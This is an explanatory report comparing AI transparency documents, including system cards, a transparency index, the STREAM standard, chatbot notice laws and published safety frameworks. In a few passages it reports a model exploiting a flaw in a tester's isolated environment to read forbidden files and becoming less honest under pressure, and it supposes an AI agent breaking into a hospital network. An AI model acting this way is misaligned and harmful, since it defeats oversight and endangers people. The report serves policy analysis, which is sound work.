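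Once the developers of the smile detector have defined its single task, they can work out whom it will affect, which groups to compare and which errors matter. Users may ask a general-purpose model for a recipe, tax advice, a computer program or a method for growing a virus. No test set represents all of these uses, and readers learn little about the risks from a list of intended uses. The developer can declare weapons work out of scope, for example, but the model may still be able to do it.

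Catastrophic risk also requires a different kind of measurement. A model card in the 2019 format reports how well a model usually performs its intended task, but a test for biological weapons risk must measure how much the model could help a determined person with a forbidden one. Testers have to remove the safeguards or try to defeat them, then supply good prompts and tools. This is called *elicitation*, and if testers do it badly, a dangerous model can get a reassuringly low score. Comparing groups of users doesn't help much, since the people at risk need not be users.

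Mitchell and colleagues expected people to adapt the template. Its ethics section already covers who might be harmed and how likely and severe the harm would be. A developer could report a weapons-capability test there, but the template has no guidance on how to conduct or describe one.

### From model card to system card

A system card covers a model and the filters, instructions and usage rules around it. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 was an influential early example. OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the one it released after safety training. It also reported on weapons, cyberattacks and an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

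Model cards and system cards are not clearly distinct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the same kind of document and traces both to the 2019 paper. System cards differ more clearly from safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes cards as reports on how a company implemented its policy at one point in time, and the framework as the policy itself.

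Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable is open to anyone and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. A card that described only the model, and not the system around it, would leave out the difference that matters most to safety.

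The document runs to about 210 pages, over a hundred times the length that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind:

| Part of the card | Approximate pages | Would a 2019 card have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, testing methods | 3 | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk tests under Anthropic's safety framework | 31 | No |
| Cyberattack abilities and safeguards | 14 | No |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 | Partly; the bias tests are closest |
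| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 | No |
| Alignment, including deception and evasion of oversight | 49 | No |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 | No |
| General capabilities | 40 | Yes, with more attention to differences between groups |

The catastrophic-risk and cyber sections take up about a fifth of the card, and parts of the alignment section bear on catastrophic risk too. These sections contain judgements as well as scores. For example, Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

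The card includes some unflattering results. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that it exploited a flaw in an outside tester's isolated environment to read files it should not have reached. Including these results makes the card more credible, but Anthropic still ran most of the tests itself and decided what to report.

The parts inherited from 2019 are much less detailed. Anthropic describes the training data in a few paragraphs as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and synthetic data. It doesn't name any of the datasets, and the introduction doesn't give the model's size.

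Anthropic seems to have settled on this layout. The card for its November models keeps the same order for the first five sections, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through one by one. Anthropic also corrects its cards after publication. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a list of changes made two days after release, including relabelled figures and a credit to an outside group for its part in a virology test. Such corrections matter more now that California accepts a system card as a way to meet a legal duty.

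### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic's card is unusually long, and a reader can't infer from it what other companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

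| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Material that was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six |

The fall in 2025 does not by itself show a collapse in transparency, because the researchers replaced many indicators and set a higher bar for others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked dropped from 74% to 30%. This matters because much of the 2024 improvement came from such reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

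Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. But a lower total could mean either that a company became more secretive or that it faced harder questions. The differences between companies in the same year are more informative, since all were scored on the same indicators. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer gained. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shared anything about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

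Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is a guess about the companies' motives, though it fits the scores.

Several leading companies now write at length about safety tests but omit facts that belonged at the top of a 2019 model card. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero in the index on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The sample card for the smile detector listed its architecture as "Convolutional Neural Net". Companies usually did report tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions,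 a gap that AB 2013 also leaves in the companies' data summaries.

However, the total score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A company earns the same point for disclosing how much water its training run used as for disclosing the level of risk at which it would act. Several indicators on risks and safeguards are directly relevant, but a company could miss all of them and still score well.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

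The European Union requires much of the basic information that leading companies leave out, but keeps most of it from the public. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice provides a standard Model Documentation Form. The form covers the provider and release date, the model's properties, distribution, licence and uses, the training process, the data, and the computing power and energy consumed.

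Who may see an entry depends on the field. The AI Office and national authorities get information when they ask for it, while the companies that build products on the model (downstream firms) get their share as a matter of course:

| Information | Regulators, on request | Downstream firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, inputs and outputs, licence | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Acceptable uses and the means of integrating the model | Yes | Yes | Optional |
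| Type and origin of training data, and how the provider curated it | Yes | Yes | Optional; a separate summary is compulsory |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, and checked it for bias | Yes | No | Optional |
| Design of the training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | No | Optional |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No | Optional |

The code encourages providers to publish parts of the form but doesn't require it. Signatories must keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years. Downstream firms can request further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and normally get an answer within 14 days. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

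This arrangement partly addresses the trade-secret objection. A company may hesitate to tell its rivals how it designed its training process, but it has less reason to hide this from an official bound by confidentiality. However, private disclosure prevents journalists and outside researchers from spotting errors in the form.

The form resembles the descriptive half of a 2019 model card. It has no section for test results, whether on bias or on biological weapons. Developers could use the data curation field to tell regulators and downstream firms that they removed hazardous biology from the training data. Evidence on systemic risk belongs in a separate report to the AI Office.

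### STREAM and the reporting of dangerous-capability tests

Neither the 2019 template nor the EU form has instructions for describing a weapons-related test of a model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard, to fill that gap for chemical and biological *benchmarks*, which are sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. It does not cover *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, or *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

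STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance.** Which danger does the test address, what score would raise or remove concern, and what does a typical question look like?
- **Construction and grading.** How many questions are there, who or what grades the answers, and how reliable is the grading?
- **Elicitation.** Which version of the model did the testers use, were its safeguards on, and what prompts and tools did it have?
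- **Performance.** What were the scores, how uncertain are they, and how did they change under other conditions?
- **Baseline.** How did human experts do on the same test, or what other comparison is there?
- **Interpretation.** What does the developer conclude, what result would have changed its mind, and did anyone disagree?

The question about safeguards matters because a model tested with its safeguards on may score low because it refuses to answer. It will then look safe until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

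When details could help an attacker, the developer can leave them out of the public document, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is stricter than redaction alone because someone outside the company has seen what is missing.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper uses "model report" for any such card. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately, the three authors resolved disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

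Together, the cards met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single card came close to that. Anthropic's best description of a test met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google's best met 5 of 19. OpenAI's descriptions ranged from 11 of 20 for one test to 8 of 22 for another. The companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. For a virology test, for example, Google could add the scores of human experts, which the other two gave, and they could add margins of error, which only Google gave.

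Those expert scores can change the meaning of a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it would still matter to a reader worried about weapons.

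The format of a test can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required choosing one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version that required choosing every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but OpenAI's result hid real progress in a dangerous area.

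None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions, for instance, even though Anthropic relied partly on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. The cards also didn't fully describe elicitation or state concretely what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

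All three cards predate STREAM, so the scores show what companies reported on their own initiative, not how well they follow the standard. All three graders had helped write the standard. They chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, and some competitors had published no card for their leading models. Current cards may do better on some points. In its September 2026 card, for example, Anthropic specifies which configuration of the model each section tested. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test clearly and completely.

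## Chatbot notices

A chatbot notice appears in the conversation itself, whereas most users never open a system card or a training-data summary. Some laws also require reminders at set intervals.

### The main laws

California has two notice laws, New York has one for companion chatbots, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers the European market.

| | SB 1001 (California) | SB 243 (California) | Companion law (New York) | Article 50(1) (EU) |
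|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone hides a bot's identity to deceive a person for a sale or a vote | A reasonable person would take the companion chatbot for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Any use of an AI companion | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless that is obvious |
| Message | It is a bot | It is artificially generated and not human | The user is not communicating with a human | The user is interacting with an AI; no set wording |
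| Timing | Not specified | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break; not specified for adults | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | By the first interaction |
| Enforcer | None named | Injured people, through private lawsuits | Attorney General | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | None set | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $15,000 per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
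| In force since | 1 July 2019 | 1 January 2026; rules for minors change in 2027 | 5 November 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

The oldest of these, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), is essentially a law against fraud. It applies only if someone hides that an account is automated in order to deceive a person about the content of a message and to obtain a purchase or a vote. It does not cover a bot that poses as a lonely widow and asks for nothing, and it seems not to cover a sales bot that has a human name but describes its product truthfully. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is exempt from liability. A 2025 bill to amend the law, recorded in LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), stalled in committee that August.

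The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers far more conversations. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because a system need not have been designed for companionship.

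New York's definition is narrower. According to AGORA's text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The bill exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. A general-purpose assistant could therefore be a companion chatbot in California but not in New York.

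The two states also differ on when an adult must get a notice. California requires one only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an operator whose chatbot is plainly artificial may not have to give one. New York requires the notice even when the user knows they are talking to a chatbot.

The EU rule applies to nearly every kind of conversational AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lets providers choose between text, speech and visual labels, as long as the information is clear and arrives by the first interaction. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice. The guidelines recommend reminders during long conversations but don't require them. They aren't binding, but they clarify that open-source systems are not exempt and that chatbots already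 on the market had to comply from 2 August 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or negotiating a contract, must disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors on 1 January 2027, but its own notice requirement does not start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion laws appear to require no periodic reminders for children. The new notice has no fixed interval and must recur "periodically during extended interactions", according to the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law also limits children's sessions to one hour by default, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared anyway.

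### The duties attached to the notice in SB 243

SB 243 also requires an operator to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Without a protocol, the operator may not let the chatbot engage with users. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

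From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

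Together, these duties look like a small version of a frontier developer's safety framework. The operator identifies a serious harm, decides what counts as a warning sign, commits to a response, publishes the plan and reports to a state office. New York's AI companion law also requires a crisis protocol, but it doesn't require operators to publish the protocol or file a yearly report.

The comparison has limits. California's legislature chose the harm and part of the response in advance, whereas a frontier developer writes many of its own rules. Operators also see suicidal messages often enough to count them and learn from them. A frontier developer can't wait for pandemics to find out whether its safeguards work, so it has to rely on tests.

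Even the count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the software detected distress better, or that the chatbot had become more popular. SB 243 doesn't require operators to report how many users they have or how many people in crisis the system missed.

Outside checks might have helped with this. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 243 included regular third-party audits and published summaries of the findings. A later analysis for the California Legislature says that self-reporting had replaced the audits and that some supporters had withdrawn. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the same year.

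### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Telling people they are dealing with a machine can greatly reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who received sales calls from people or voice bots. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers. When a bot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities had not changed.

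Disclosure can also make people less cooperative. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had almost 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, they report that bots passing as human were better than people at getting partners to cooperate. The bots lost this advantage when partners knew they were bots.

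Labels did much less against political persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. According to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, the labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

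These results are compatible. A customer on a sales call has to decide whether to trust the caller, while someone reading a short argument can judge it on its merits. If that explains the difference, a notice protects people best when the deception is about who is speaking, and much less when a persuasive chatbot is honest about being one.

Emotional support is closer to what companion chatbots offer. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies, but people felt less heard once they learned an AI had written them. A legislator worried about emotional dependence might welcome that loss of comfort even if lonely users would not.

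None of these experiments tested a reminder three hours into a conversation with a companion chatbot that the user already knew was artificial. The evidence for the three-hour interval in the California and New York laws is therefore indirect at best.

### Whether reminders can harm distressed users

The theory behind New York's reminder is that an interruption disrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment" to an AI, as a supporter quoted by the public broadcaster WSKG (2025) argued.

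Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) dispute this theory in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. People who seek out a companion chatbot usually know it is a machine, and many become attached to it anyway. Some may confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. For an isolated person, a reminder that their main source of support isn't human could deepen the loneliness that led them to the chatbot.

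This argument describes a plausible risk based on research about how people relate to chatbots, but it does not measure how often mandatory reminders cause harm. It still shows why legislators shouldn't assume that more frequent notices are safer. A reminder in the middle of a conversation about suicide could be badly timed, while a referral to a crisis line at the same moment could be useful. Researchers could test this by varying the timing and wording of reminders and measuring users' distress afterwards, though they would need careful safeguards for participants.

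### A chatbot user and a hospital

Suppose a man has spent a week talking to someone he believes is a woman in another city. He then sees a notice that she is a chatbot. He can leave, look for human company, or continue the conversation, knowing it is with a chatbot.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI is much less useful to someone who already knows that. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is openly an AI product, so a notice would probably have told him nothing new. The crisis protocol is more relevant to a case like his because it governs what the chatbot does when a user is in danger.

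Suppose an AI system gets into a hospital's network through a software flaw and locks the patient records, so ambulances have to go elsewhere and patients die. The hospital never used the system, and the attack need not involve a conversation with anyone. The European Commission's guidelines exclude exchanges between machines when the outputs are not intended to reach a person. A notice would not restore the records even if the guidelines covered those exchanges.

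A notice could help if the attack began with a conversation, such as an email in which an AI agent poses as a supplier and asks a nurse for her password. Under the EU guidelines, providers should design agents to disclose that they are AI whenever the agents are reasonably likely to interact with a person. But a criminal has an incentive to remove that feature or choose a model without it.

The hospital would benefit more from information that reached other people earlier. Test results might show that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and a safety framework might commit the developer to restricting the model. A report of an earlier attack could prompt officials to warn hospitals.

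EU law contains one direct link between notices and frontier safety. The Commission's guidelines allow providers to include measures that identify AI interactions in their efforts to reduce systemic risk, where appropriate. This could make sense for a model that might impersonate people on a huge scale, but it would do little against a network intrusion.

### When consumer law borrows from frontier law

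Newsom had vetoed a stricter child-safety bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have stopped companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging suicide. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes his promise to build on SB 243 instead. He signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Parts of it look much more like SB 53 than like a chatbot notice:

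| | SB 53 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Safety framework | Child safety policy |
| Work before release | Model report | Documented assessment of risks to children |
| Outside check | None required | Independent audit every two years, the first by 2029 at the latest for existing chatbots |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for audits, until 2032 |
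| Incidents | Developers report to the state | The public can report to operators and, from 2028, to the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |

The shared revenue threshold suggests that legislators had similar companies in mind, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied SB 53, since risk assessments and audits are common in other areas of law. The consumer law's audit requirements are now stricter than the frontier law's. Operators must give the Attorney General a summary of each audit and publish a shorter one.

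Adam's Law also addresses the poor explanations of tests that Reed and colleagues often found in system cards. Operators must cite the public benchmarks they consulted and describe any other evaluations. If they relied only on public benchmarks, they must justify that choice. The law requires operators to document the risk assessment but not to publish it in full. Parents get the child safety policy, which needs only a "high-level description". Similarly loose wording led to vague summaries under AB 2013.

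Under Adam's Law, companies can reuse a risk assessment made for another law if it has a "substantially similar scope and effect". That could save work if several states require child-safety assessments. An SB 53 assessment of biological weapons would probably not qualify, because Adam's Law concerns harms to children from using a chatbot, including psychological harm, privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination. A company might reuse its staff, testing procedures and document layout, but would still need a separate analysis.

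LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. New York's second law, signed on 28 October and in force from 1 January 2027, bans 12 broad categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that California had built a governance framework with assessments and audits, whereas New York relied on prohibitions with unclear boundaries.

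Utah's HB 286, introduced in 2026, would have required large frontier developers to publish both a public safety plan for catastrophic risks and a separate child protection plan for risks to young chatbot users. A developer could not have met the catastrophic risk requirement by writing only about children. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not pass in that year's regular session.

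## Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of promises about what a company will do. Training-data summaries and model cards describe a product that already exists, and a chatbot notice gives the user one fact about the product. A framework that was accurate when published can fail a year later because the company has broken or rewritten its promises, whereas inaccuracies in the other documents are usually there from the day they appear.

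SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, commits to testing, and states what it will do if a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it enables an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at thresholds this severe until it had adequate safeguards.

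AI companies developed these documents themselves. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, companies at an AI summit in Seoul pledged to publish frameworks, and twelve eventually did. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that frameworks were already an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The framework duty therefore takes its template from voluntary safety policies, not from consumer law.

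### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it, carry it out and comply with it. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
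3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
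9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. Under the second topic, a developer must explain how it sets thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. Under the fifth, a developer that rarely uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by describing its limited use of them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives the government some power to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be as it implements the law.

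A developer's published framework is legally enforceable largely because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If a developer promises to test a model before release and then skips the test, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for that violation, even though no other part of SB 53 requires the test. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers that redact parts of a framework must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

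This arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague. If one company writes that it will pause training when a model passes a certain test, and another writes that it may consider further safeguards as appropriate, only the first has made a promise that a court could easily find broken. Cautious lawyers at the second company would therefore advise against making its wording more specific.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a "material modification", which the statute doesn't define, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The rule doesn't require advance notice, so it seems a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the new rule and publish the revised framework a few weeks later.

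### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists Illinois's SB 315 and a Michigan bill alongside the California and New York laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) likewise groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

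Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, noted that the two laws still differ in ways that could affect compliance. For frameworks, the most important difference may be the rule-making power of New York's new office, which might let the state require more detail without passing another law. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards can substitute for the state's own.

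The EU's approach differs more. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI has a Safety and Security chapter for models that pose systemic risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for large frontier developers | No, but the AI Act's underlying duties are |
| Who must receive the framework? | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office |
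| Who decides what a good framework contains? | Mostly the developer, within ten topics | The code, which sets criteria for risk management |
| What must accompany a change? | A justification | A changelog explaining how and why the framework changed |
| How soon? | Within 30 days of a material modification | Within five business days of an update |

The EU approach gives the regulator more information, and sooner, while California's is more useful to outsiders because journalists and researchers can read the framework themselves. Both require a review at least every twelve months.

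The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects California, New York and Illinois to shape national policy, partly because many frontier developers will probably comply with the strictest common standard. If they follow it everywhere, any demanding paperwork rule would apply in practice well beyond the state that wrote it.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted areas:

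- **risk identification**, or finding out what could go wrong;
- **risk analysis**, or deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it;
- **risk treatment**, or putting safeguards in place and checking that they keep working;
- **risk governance**, or who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They graded only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, because a practice described in a paper may have been a one-off.

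| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
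| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately ambitious. The companies' existing commitments are a more useful benchmark. A company that adopted the best one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best commitments together would score 75% and the median was 20%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. In risk analysis, the best commitments together would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

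Some of the weakest areas are topics that SB 53 covers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, the second topic. Many wrote of "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. No company set a clear, measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals. The median score for measures against loss of control, which bear on the tenth topic, was 6%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already thought of, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference.

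A framework could have all these weaknesses and still address each of the ten topics. "Meaningful uplift" is a loose threshold, which California may or may not accept, depending on how much detail the state decides to require. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

Several frameworks also let a company lower its safeguards if its competitors have weaker ones. In the scored version of its framework, Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the total risk would then be small. This is defensible for one company, but if every company reasons this way, each one that lowers its safeguards gives the others grounds to lower theirs. A developer that used such a clause would still be complying with its framework.

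The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. Three of the researchers had helped write the standard they based the criteria on, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

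The ranking also depends on which evidence graders count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here because its written commitments were more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores are also becoming dated, because six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since replaced the versions that the team graded.

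### What changes when companies revise their frameworks

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. xAI dropped its promise to have its safeguards tested externally. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes.

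Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made this kind of comparison quantitatively across twelve revisions by seven companies. The study covers 710 commitments, each traced from one version to the next or identified as new. A change counted as material if it went beyond rewording and altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

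For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. That account might be a changelog or a blog post. There were three possible answers, and one real example of each shows the difference:

- **Announced.** Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog says exactly that.
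- **Partly announced.** Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version contained only a discretionary clause on third-party testing, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

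The Microsoft example also suggests that legal templates can weaken existing practices. California and the EU both require a yearly review, and Microsoft seems to have treated that minimum as a reason to do less than before.

Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. On the strict measure, readers could not identify 252 of the changes (64%) from the company's account. On the lenient measure, they could not identify 118 (30%). The difference is the changes that the company mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened.

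| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
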